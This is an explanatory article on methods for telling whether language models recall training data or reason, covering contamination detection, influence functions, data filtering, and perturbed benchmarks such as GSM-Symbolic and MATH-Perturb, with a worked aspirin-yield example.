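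Shi and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia articles about events, half from before the models were trained and half from after. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing. Min-K% averaged 0.72, compared with 0.67 for a plain average over all tokens. It reached 0.88 on 512-word excerpts from books, with GPT-3 as the model. The method works better on long texts and large models, and worse when the training data is larger or the text appears in it fewer times. Exam questions are hard to detect because they are short. The Wikipedia comparison also somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, since articles about new events contain new names, to which a model would assign low probability whether or not it had stored the older articles.

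The results are poor for research papers. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% scores 51 to 55 on text from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and 74 to 83 on computer code. Guessing would score 50. A successor, Min-K%++, which *Gap-K%* (2026) describes as normalising each token's log-probability before averaging, does no better on the papers (50 to 55).

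One study found a much larger gap between seen and unseen papers, but it is hard to interpret. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, built a set of questions called SciUnlearn from scientific papers in the training data of OLMo, a model whose developers publish that data. They compared these questions with 97 samples from papers published in 2025, which the data does not contain. The average negative log-likelihood was 0.24 for the seen papers and 3.88 for the unseen ones (lower means more probable). The Min-K% score, reported as a probability instead of a logarithm, was 0.73 for the seen papers and 0.47 for the unseen ones.

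However, Paul and colleagues had already tested OLMo on the questions about seen papers and dropped claims on which it did badly. They describe no such filter for the 2025 papers. On the unseen papers, OLMo also seems to have got some answers right and others badly wrong. If every answer had a probability of about 0.47, the negative log-likelihood would be near 0.76, so the actual value of 3.88 means that the model gave some answers a high probability and others almost none. The comparison may therefore mostly be between questions that OLMo can answer and questions that it sometimes can't. Exposure in training probably explains some of the gap, but the experiment doesn't show how much. Paul and colleagues accept that the likelihood gap alone cannot separate memorisation from every form of generalisation.

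### Newly written twins of old questions

Another way to check for contamination is to write new questions that match the old ones as closely as possible and compare a model's scores on the two sets. This requires only the model's answers. The classic example is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), which used this method for GSM8k, a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The researchers had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and kept the set private.

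A fall in a model's score is evidence of contamination only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. Three checks compared their difficulty. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. People solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two models trained before GSM8k existed scored about the same on both sets.

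In the summary they published in May 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported drops of up to 13% from the old set to the new one. They revised the maximum to 8% in a later version of the paper, and that is the better figure to use. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The frontier models at the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

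A model trained on the old problems could still solve new ones. Phi-2, a small model, dropped by 6% on the new problems but still got more than half of them right. The frontier models may have kept their scores because they reasoned well enough that training on GSM8k made no difference, or because their developers had removed it from the training data. Zhang and colleagues lean towards better reasoning, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to clean the data for that model alone.

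They also compared these drops with the probability each model gave the GSM8k text. Models that gave it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest. The Llemma models gave the text a high probability, yet their scores barely dropped. Their developers had published the training data and found a few GSM8k problems in it, so a little contamination doesn't necessarily raise a score. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training on synthetic data leaked the solution steps without the problems themselves. A likelihood test on the questions would miss this sort of leak.

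Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it. Even testing a model on new twin problems can't show whether it has a stored procedure for that type of problem, because the new problems need the same procedures as the old ones.

### Searching the training data

Researchers who have a model's training data can search it for a text directly, instead of inferring from probabilities whether the model was trained on that text. The largest public tool for this is OLMoTrace, which takes an answer from an OLMo model and finds the parts that appear word for word in the model's training data, a collection of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that a search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens.

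The search is fast because the program sorts the training data in advance. Each position in the data becomes an entry consisting of the text that starts there, and the program puts these entries in dictionary order. To look up a passage, it finds where the passage would fall in the sorted list. The entry with the longest matching beginning must be one of the two neighbours, so one look-up is enough. The program repeats this for the text starting at each token of the answer and discards matches that lie inside longer ones.

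Many of the remaining matches are stock phrases. To remove them, the program multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the smallest products, which are the long ones with unusual words. For an answer of 450 tokens it keeps 23. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer.

A match between a model's answer and a training document doesn't prove that the model used the document. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo correctly solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and one line of its solution calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210. The same line appears word for word in OLMo's training data. The model may have recalled it, but anyone who applies the standard formula will write that line too. Liu and colleagues warn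 against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer.

Failing to find a match doesn't prove that the model reasoned, either. A model can state a stored fact in new words or repeat a passage with small changes, and an exact search will find nothing useful. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this with code and found that renaming the variables often kept OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first, because each new name interrupted the match. Replacing "flask" with "beaker" throughout a chemistry answer would cause the same problem.

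So a search is most useful for particular details. If a model's answer gives 2.52 g for the aspirin yield and the training data contains Houston Community College's sample report, which has the same rounding error, recall is a good explanation. If 2.52 g appears nowhere in the data, the model probably made the rounding error itself.

### Estimating what each document contributed

A search finds documents that resemble an answer. Influence functions estimate which documents made the answer more likely, whether or not they resemble it. Computing these estimates requires the model's weights as well as its training data.

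Instead of training a new model without each document, influence functions estimate the effect in three steps:

1. Training looks for the weights *θ* that give the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the training text. Call the best weights *θ\**.
2. Now count one document *x* slightly more heavily, by an amount *ε*. The best weights shift a little, at a rate of $d\theta^*/d\epsilon = -\mathbf{H}^{-1}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, \theta^*)$. The gradient ∇*L* describes how the document's loss changes as each weight changes. The Hessian **H** describes how sharply the total loss curves around *θ\**. Where it curves sharply, the weights move less.
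3. Let *f* be the log-probability of the answer. Multiplying the shift in the weights by the gradient of *f* gives the document's influence on the answer:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top}\, \mathbf{H}^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, \theta^*)$$

Suppose a model had only one weight. Increasing it lowers the document's loss (gradient −0.6) and raises the log-probability of the answer (gradient 0.5). The curvature is 2. The influence is −0.5 × (1/2) × (−0.6) = +0.15, so this document makes the answer more likely. A negative value would mean it makes the answer less likely.

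A real model has billions of weights, and the Hessian has a row and a column for each, so nobody can compute it exactly. Researchers approximate it, for example by treating the model's layers as independent. Even then, scoring all the pretraining data for a single question would take about as much computation as the pretraining did.

### Documents behind facts and documents behind worked solutions

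*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to compare recall and reasoning in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model was given 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest in the world, and 40 mathematical problems to solve step by step. The problems were two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points, and solving linear equations. Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents from the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on every answer.

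| | Factual questions | Worked problems |
|---|---|---|
| Does a document that influences one answer influence others of the same type? | Mostly not | Yes, in three of the four combinations of model and task |
| Influence of a typical document, relative to the information in the answer | Higher, and varies a lot between questions | Usually lower, and steadier |
| Answer present in the 500 most influential documents | 55% of questions (smaller model), 30% (larger) | Two questions (smaller model), none (larger) |
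| Common sources of influential documents | Wikipedia and trivia | Mathematics, code, and question-and-answer sites |

For the factual questions, the models seem to have drawn on particular documents that contained the fact, and for the worked problems, on documents that explained or used the method. On the slope problems, documents that gave the method as a formula or as code were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 problems with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. One of these documents was a short JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line from two points.

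For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, Ruis and colleagues found the results of individual steps in the sample, but in documents that ranked below the top 500. They also repeated the experiment with control questions that looked like the mathematical problems but needed no reasoning, and mostly did not find the shared influence. The pattern therefore probably does not come only from the questions' similar wording, though they think some of it reflects the formatting of the steps.

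They expected influence to be more concentrated for factual questions, assuming that recall depends on a few key documents, but for the larger model it was slightly more concentrated for the worked problems. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to store it, which would spread the influence over many documents, though they say the result might be noise.

A more serious difficulty is that Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the pretraining data, so they may have missed rare documents that contained the answers to the worked problems. They consider this unlikely, because the documents they did find were plainly relevant, and because a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. That argument is good for arithmetic but would be weaker for specialist chemistry, where the relevant documents really are rare. They also left out the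 effects of fine-tuning, and they do not claim that models never solve problems by retrieval.

On the earlier four-point scale, the models in this study were probably applying stored procedures to new values. If specialist chemistry works the same way, a model's calculation of the aspirin yield should depend on many pages about limiting reagents, most of which never mention aspirin, while its answer for the number of drops of acid should depend on the lab sheets that give that number.

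### Controlling what the model reads

The most direct way to find out what a text contributed is to control whether, and in what form, the model trains on it. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2023) did this in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* with biographies of invented people, whom the models couldn't have learned about anywhere else. Each biography gave facts such as a date of birth, a university and an employer. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

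When each person had a single biography in fixed wording, the models learned the biographies almost perfectly but usually failed the questions about people in the other half. When each person had several biographies, with varied wording and sentence order, the models answered most of these questions correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li then examined the models' internal states and found that models trained on single biographies had linked a person's employer to the words before it in the text, while models trained on varied biographies had linked it to the person's name, which a question supplies.

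So a model may complete a truncated lab sheet perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about its contents. This is another reason not to treat a successful completion as proof that the answer came from that sheet. It also suggests that a model should easily recall the aspirin preparation in any form, because so many colleges have written their own version of it.

Removing knowledge from a model after training is hard. Paul and colleagues wrote the SciUnlearn questions to test such removal. They divided the questions about each scientific claim into two sets with different wording, then trained OLMo further to stop it from answering one of the sets. With one common method, its score on that set fell from 94% to 58% for computer science questions, but its score on the other set barely changed, going from 89% to 88%. The training had mostly suppressed answers to particular questions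 without removing the claims from the model. In one run with a Llama model, both scores fell sharply, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, also fell from 65% to 47%.

The alternative is to leave the text out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered documents on a hazardous area of biology out of the pretraining data, trained models of about 7 billion weights on the rest, and compared them with models trained on all the data. The models trained on filtered data did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the missing subject, but their general knowledge and abilities were largely unaffected. They could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt.

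This is good evidence that the unfiltered models relied on recall for those questions, since the filtered models could not work out the answers from the rest of their training. But these models were small by 2026 standards, and a larger one with a reasoning mode might derive more from general science. The filter also removed a whole subject, so it is unclear whether the filtered models lacked the answers themselves or the background needed to reach them.

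A narrower filter, like the one Hartmann and colleagues suggest for single facts, would help tell these apart. For aspirin, a developer could leave every page on its preparation out of the training text, keep the rest of organic chemistry, and see whether the resulting model still gets a yield of 2.61 g.

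## Changing the question and seeing whether the answer follows

Few people can train a model without the aspirin pages, but anyone who can put questions to a model can test it with changed questions, in four steps:

1. Change one detail on which the answer depends.
2. Work out the new answer without using the model, and have a second person check it.
3. Ask the model both versions in separate conversations, with web search and code switched off. Ask each version several times, because a model can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next.
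4. Mark every answer, and count how often the model gives the old answer to the new question.

The count in step 4 is usually more informative than the score, because a model can do worse on changed questions for many reasons, but few of them would lead it to give the exact figure that was correct for the original question.

### Two changes to the aspirin question

In the original question, 2.00 g of salicylic acid and 5.0 mL of acetic anhydride give at most 2.61 g of aspirin, and the salicylic acid runs out first. Suppose the tester cuts the anhydride to 1.0 mL, which is 1.08 g, or 10.6 mmol. That is less than the 14.5 mmol of salicylic acid, so the anhydride is now the limiting reagent and the maximum falls to 1.91 g.

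Alternatively, the tester can keep the quantities and replace acetic anhydride with propionic anhydride, which transfers a group with three carbons instead of two. The product is then 2-propionyloxybenzoic acid, `CCC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`, a close relative of aspirin with a molar mass of 194.19 g/mol. The anhydride is still in excess (about 39 mmol), so 14.5 mmol of salicylic acid gives at most 2.81 g.

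| Changed question | Model's answer | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 mL of acetic anhydride | 1.91 g | Correct |
| | 1.76 g | Slip: took 1.0 mL to weigh 1.0 g |
| | 1.80 g | Slip: cut 0.0106 mol to 0.010 mol |
| | 2.61 g | Stored answer, or no check for the limiting reagent |
| 5.0 mL of propionic anhydride | 2.81 g | Correct |
| | 2.72 g | Slip: cut 0.0145 mol to 0.014 mol |
| | 2.61 g | Stored answer, or the molar mass of aspirin |

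A tester can recognise a slip by reproducing the model's number with a single mistake in an otherwise correct calculation. An answer of 1.76 g is wrong, but it is good evidence that the model calculated something from the new volume.

A model could reach the old answer, 2.61 g, to the 1.0 mL question by calculation as well as by recall. Lab sheets supply the anhydride in excess, so the model may have learned to start from the salicylic acid every time, which gives 2.61 g. It would get the same figure if it calculated as though each molecule of anhydride could convert two molecules of salicylic acid. Raising the salicylic acid to 2.50 g separates these mistakes from recall. The right answer is still 1.91 g, but both mistakes now give 3.26 g, so a model that answers 2.61 g has almost certainly retrieved it.

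### Judging a drop in the score

A single pair of questions is weak evidence, so suppose the tester writes 100 pairs, and the model answers 90 of the originals and 78 of the variants correctly. Because the questions are paired, the tester can also see in which pairs the model got one version right and the other wrong.

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 75 | 15 |
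| Original wrong | 3 | 7 |

McNemar's test looks only at the 18 pairs in which the two results differ. If the change made no difference, each of these pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3:

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{18}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{18} = \frac{2 \times 988}{262144} \approx 0.008$$

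So chance alone would rarely produce this drop. The same 12-point drop would be weaker evidence if the model had lost 22 pairs and gained 10 (*p* ≈ 0.05), because its answers would be changing often in both directions. An exact calculation is the right choice for a test of this size because, according to *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, tend to understate the uncertainty badly on small specialist tests.

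The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Fifty variants of one question aren't independent, because a model that can't do that type of problem will probably fail most of them.

A small *p*-value shows that the change lowered the score but not why. The variant may be harder. The 1.0 mL question is harder for students too, since one who never checks for the limiting reagent gets the original right and the variant wrong. A useful control changes the numbers but keeps the steps the same, such as 2.40 g of salicylic acid and 6.0 mL of acetic anhydride, which give at most 3.13 g of aspirin. A model that also fails this version probably depends on the original numbers. If it fails only the 1.0 mL version, it more likely relies on a stored assumption about which reagent runs out.

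The variant may also be ambiguous. If the tester swaps in propionic anhydride and still asks how much *aspirin* the reaction gives, the strict answer is none, but a helpful chemist might assume the word was left in by mistake and answer 2.81 g. Asking for the name and mass of the product avoids this. A variant shouldn't count if two chemists disagree on its answer.

The most direct control is to give both versions of the questions to people. If chemistry students also lose 12 points, the model's drop is about what the extra difficulty would cause. If they lose 2, the other 10 need another explanation. Zhang and colleagues timed people on old and new problems when they wrote GSM1k, but most of the best-known studies of changed questions lack a human comparison.

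### Changing the rules of a task

A tester can also change the rules instead of the quantities, as Wu and colleagues did in their eleven altered tasks. The models added in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, judged chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and worked with an invented version of Python that numbered the items of a list from 1 instead of 0. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63, so a model that answers 62 has added in base 10.

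A model could also fail because it misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added an easier comprehension check to each task. For base 9, they asked which whole number comes after a given one. If a model counts past 8 correctly but adds incorrectly, it understood the instruction and had trouble applying the rule.

Recall explains less of the models' lower scores under the altered rules if the altered tasks were also harder. People practise base 10 all their lives, and would also make more mistakes in base 9. To help separate difficulty from familiarity, Wu and colleagues included bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, and bases 9 and 11, which are rare. They didn't claim that the altered rules were new to the models, since base 9 arithmetic and chess variants already exist, so a good score on an altered task doesn't rule out recall.

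The aspirin question can also be posed with an altered rule. Suppose each molecule of salicylic acid needed four molecules of acetic anhydride. The 5.0 mL of anhydride would then be enough for only 13.2 mmol of salicylic acid, and the maximum yield of aspirin would be 2.38 g. To check that the model understood the new rule, one could ask it how many molecules of anhydride ten molecules of salicylic acid use up.

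### GSM-Symbolic: new numbers in old problems

The most disputed experiment of this sort used school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 variants that take the same steps to solve as the originals. They tested 25 models, showing each one eight worked examples before every question.

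GSM-Symbolic also includes harder versions of its questions, made by adding conditions. One template asks for the cost of a phone call when the price per minute drops after ten minutes, and the harder versions add a second price drop and then a discount on large bills. A final set adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

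| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing only the names in a question affected scores less than changing the numbers. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores, and showing a model eight worked solutions to the same question, with different values and without the clause, mostly didn't restore them. The researchers hypothesised that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated solution steps from their training data.

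Changing the names and numbers made little difference for the strongest models in the table, so the evidence for recall comes from the smaller models and from the irrelevant clauses.

### Objections to GSM-Symbolic, and the replies

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov reanalysed the published scores of 25 models. When they tested each model separately, only 3 did significantly worse on the new names and numbers, and one (Llama3-8b) did significantly better. Taken together, the models showed a downward trend, but the evidence for it was weak (*p* = 0.047 for the largest models of each family and 0.078 for the smallest).

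They also objected to Mirzadeh and colleagues treating variation in scores as a warning sign. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores on the 50 sets of variants were about 15 points apart. But if a model has a steady 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically differ by about 18 points, so a 15-point range is unremarkable.

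Ivanova and her co-authors' more serious objection is that the variants can use larger numbers than the original questions, which leads to more arithmetic mistakes even when a model sets up the problem correctly. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print as an example, the original question has 62 toys, but the variants draw that number from between 100 and 500. Using a separate addition test, Ivanova's group estimated that this would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on that template by 4.5 points, compared with the 5.9 points it lost over the whole set. For Llama-3-8B the estimated reduction was only 0.8 points. The estimates cover only one of the 100 templates, so they show that large numbers could explain much of a drop but don't establish that they did.

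In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the critics' statistical assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question should get every version of it right, and someone who doesn't should get every version wrong, so answers should not be modelled as weighted coin tosses. They report that Gemma2-9b sometimes solved a question but failed it when only the names were changed.

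Pairing each variant with its original is more informative than comparing totals, which is why McNemar's test uses the pairs. But an occasional failure after a change of name shows only that a model is unreliable, not that it was recalling the answer, just as a student who miscopies a number may still understand the problem.

They also checked the arithmetic. Of the equations Gemma2-9b-it wrote, 98.9% were correct on the original problems and 98.3% on the variants. If a solution contains four equations and the errors are independent, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the score fell by 8. This suggests that arithmetic errors explain some of the drop, but probably not most of it.

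Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the downloadable models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Eight models performed significantly differently on the variants than on the originals. The variants contained larger numbers, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

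Długosz and colleagues then varied the wording and format of the eight worked examples. For five of the eight models, the effect disappeared with all four alternative formats. Phi-2 did significantly worse on the variants when it wrote its solutions in words, but not when it wrote a program for a computer to run, so it was probably making arithmetic errors. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no explanation other than learned patterns.

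However, a result that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and an experiment with 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of two or three points. Długosz and colleagues also tested no recent models and none with more than 30 billion weights, so their findings mainly correct the account of what small models did in 2024.

### Irrelevant clauses and the models of 2026

None of this explains the drops caused by irrelevant clauses, which ICLR Blogposts found to be significant for every model. Ambiguity may explain many of them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 rerun of the test with GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

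Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their irrelevant clauses, so the new run used 945 usable clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. One of these mentions that Luis had taken 3 unpaid days off in February, in a question about a later month. A rejected clause describes 3 of a player's baskets as "later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which a careful reader might well include in the calculation. On the 117 questions with truly irrelevant clauses, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

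This is fairly good evidence that strong models can ignore a plainly irrelevant clause. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did about as well on the clean questions as the newer models, so at least part of its original 32-point drop probably came from the clauses rather than a failure to reason.

The filter could make the models look better than they are. GPT-5.5 would tend to label a clause that misleads it as relevant or ambiguous, so the filter may have removed the clauses that mislead models. Claude Opus 4.6 also sorted the clauses and kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. The drops were indistinguishable from zero on either selection, but human judges would be a better check. At least one of the published examples from 2024 is unambiguous. A shopper buys supplies at stated prices, the question asks what he should pay now, and a clause adds that prices were 10% cheaper last year. The answer is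 $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and gave $261.90.

### MATH-Perturb: the old method stops working

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can tell that a familiar method no longer applies, which changing the numbers doesn't test. Twelve PhD students took the hardest problems in MATH, a public collection of American high school competition problems, and wrote two versions of each with as few edits as possible. The original method still solves the simple version, though the answer changes, but it fails on the hard version. After quality checks, 279 problems remained in each set.

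| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.27% | 94.98% | 78.49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.47% | 91.04% | 78.14% |
| GPT-4o | 67.03% | 62.01% | 39.43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.52% | 58.42% | 38.71% |

Huang and colleagues report a 16.49-point drop for o1-mini, which is the gap between its scores on the simple and hard versions. The drop from the original problems to the hard versions is 15.78 points.

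Since o1-mini did as well on the simple versions as on the originals, it wasn't relying on stored final answers. Some smaller models may have been. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised for mathematics, solved 32% of the original problems from the part of MATH published for training, but only 5% of those from the part reserved for testing. After a simple change to the numbers in the problems, it solved 7% of the first group and 8% of the second. Developers are free to train on the first group, so the loss of the model's advantage there is strong evidence of recall.

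The drop on the hard versions is more difficult to interpret, because they are harder by design and Huang and colleagues didn't test people on them, but the models' wrong answers help to interpret it. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen in order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second person must now have the middle seat, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

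Huang and colleagues examined 20 of each model's errors and estimated that memorised methods or assumptions caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With only 20 errors, the 40% could reasonably be anything from about 20% to 64%. For most models, fewer than one in ten errors on the hard versions repeated the old final answer, though the share was higher for o1-mini and two Gemini models. Counting repeated answers would therefore miss most of this kind of recall, in which a model applies the old method to the new problem and gets a new wrong number. In the aspirin example, a model would make this mistake by answering 3.26 g for 2.50 g of salicylic acid and 1.0 mL of anhydride.

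Including the original problem and its solution in the prompt helped nearly all the models on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it let the larger commercial models solve 24 to 40% of the problems they had failed, but it also misled them, as a memorized example can, into a similar number of new errors. Most models therefore had a net gain of under 5 points.

The models in this study date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the drop may be different for 2026 models. The study's design is still the best of those described here, because the simple versions control for the effect of changing the numbers, and the wrong answers can show whether a model followed the old method.

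### Removing the right option

Multiple-choice questions allow an easier change. Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in medical questions with "none of the other answers". In an aspirin question with the options 1.44 g, 2.61 g, 9.53 g and 14.5 g, this option would replace 2.61 g. A model that calculates the yield would find its result missing and choose "none of the other answers", while a model that only recognises 2.61 g as a familiar figure would no longer have that figure among its options.

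A lower score on such questions could have other causes. The model now has to reject three options with confidence instead of picking the best of four, which is harder for people too. In medicine, the second-best treatment may be a defensible choice once the best one is gone, so a doctor needs to check each altered question. Models may also have learned from past exams that options like "none of the other answers" are seldom correct. And a model that always chose that option would get full marks on the altered questions without reading them. To catch this, a tester should mix in questions where the new option replaces a wrong answer, so that the original answer is still right.

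### Changing one atom

In chemistry, the natural way to change a question slightly is to edit the molecule. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Truly Generalize in the Molecular Domain?*, took molecules from the training data of chemistry language models and generated variants a set number of edits away, each edit being a small change to the network of atoms and bonds. For example, putting sulfur in place of the oxygen that links aspirin's acetyl group to the ring, which gives `CC(=O)Sc1ccccc1C(=O)O`, would be one edit. The researchers found that even a single edit could substantially reduce performance on common molecular tasks. Tuning the models to base their predictions on examples of similar molecules made them somewhat more robust.

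This is consistent with models doing well on questions close to their training data, and it is more recent than most of the mathematical evidence. However, it concerns models for molecular tasks, and general models with a reasoning mode may behave differently. An edit can also make a question harder for reasons unrelated to the training data, since an unusual molecule may be difficult to describe or predict.

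A control that changes the text but not the molecule would help. *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* (2026) pairs molecules that differ by one structural edit, with 1,000 pairs for each of ten types of edit, and adds two sets of pairs in which only the SMILES string differs. It examines the models' internal representations of molecules, not their answers, but the same control would work for answers. If a model does as badly after a change of notation as after a change of atom, the drop comes from an unfamiliar string and is weak evidence about the model's grasp of chemistry.

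## Separating missing facts from failed steps

A changed question can show that a model gets an answer wrong without showing why. Calculating an aspirin yield takes facts, such as the density of acetic anhydride, and steps, such as finding the limiting reagent. For 2.00 g of salicylic acid and 1.0 mL of anhydride, the correct yield is 1.91 g. A model that answers 1.76 g has the steps right but the density wrong. A model that answers 2.61 g may know every number but never check which reagent runs out first. Looking up the density fixes the first error, but a model that skips the check will make the same mistake with other compounds.

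When a model seems to lack a fact, the fact may be absent from its weights, or the model may have failed to retrieve it for that question. A tester can separate missing facts from failed reasoning steps by supplying the facts, replacing them with invented ones, or keeping the steps and moving the problem to another science.

### Supplying the facts

The simplest test is to put the facts in the prompt and ask again. Deep Ignorance did this with its filtered models. If a model corrects its answer from 1.76 g to 1.91 g once the prompt gives the density as 1.08 g/mL, it lacked the density or couldn't retrieve it. If it still answers 2.61 g when the prompt gives every density, molar mass and ratio, it is failing at a step. The prompt should contain only facts, because a hint such as "the anhydride runs out first" does the step for the model.

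*A³-Bench* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind, with 2,198 problems, 600 of them in chemistry. For each problem, experts chose the relevant "anchors" (concepts, principles and formulas) and "attractors" (solution templates and worked examples) from a library. Ten models answered the problems without hints, with hints that a program retrieved from the whole library, and with the hints the experts chose. The chemistry averages below and the overall average for the program's hints are calculated from the paper's scores for each model.

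| Average over ten models | All subjects | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 34.71% | 37.6% |
| Hints retrieved by a program | 39.4% | 32.1% |
| Hints chosen by experts | 48.19% | 49.0% |

The experts' hints raised the average by 13.48 points. More than half of the answers were still wrong, so missing knowledge was only part of these models' difficulty. The program's hints lowered the chemistry scores of seven of the ten models, including Qwen3-30B, which dropped from 52.67% to 30.67%. A tester who supplies the wrong facts can therefore create errors that look like failed steps.

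The 13-point gain measures more than missing facts, because a solution template also tells a model which steps to take. Zhang and colleagues found that knowledge errors and reasoning errors both became much rarer with the experts' hints. In their opening example, GPT-5 gets a physics problem about a belt wrong because it doesn't consider the kinetic energy theorem, and gets it right once the prompt mentions the theorem. GPT-5 almost certainly has that theorem in its weights, so the hint supplied the idea of using it.

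Some of the scores are hard to believe. Gemini-2.5-Flash got 4.5% on physics without hints, while Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, got 23.3%. A problem with the format or length of Gemini's answers would explain this better than a lack of physics knowledge. All ten models had higher averages with the experts' hints, so the overall gain doesn't depend on one model.

### Replacing the facts with invented ones

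A model given real facts in a question may still recall the whole answer, but it can't if the facts are invented. Suppose 2.00 g of an invented solid P (160.0 g/mol) reacts one to one with 1.5 mL of an invented liquid Q (1.20 g/mL, 90.0 g/mol) to give a solid R (200.0 g/mol) and a by-product. There are 12.5 mmol of P and 20.0 mmol of Q, so at most 2.50 g of R can form. If a model answers 2.50 g but fails the same question about real compounds when the data are left out, it probably doesn't know the data for those compounds.

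Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to documents in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent, so that casualties still added up to their total and events stayed in order. An AI model drafted the material and 15 people checked it, correcting almost half of the question-and-answer pairs. The original and fictitious documents contain everything needed to answer, except for some questions where the right response is that the document doesn't give the information.

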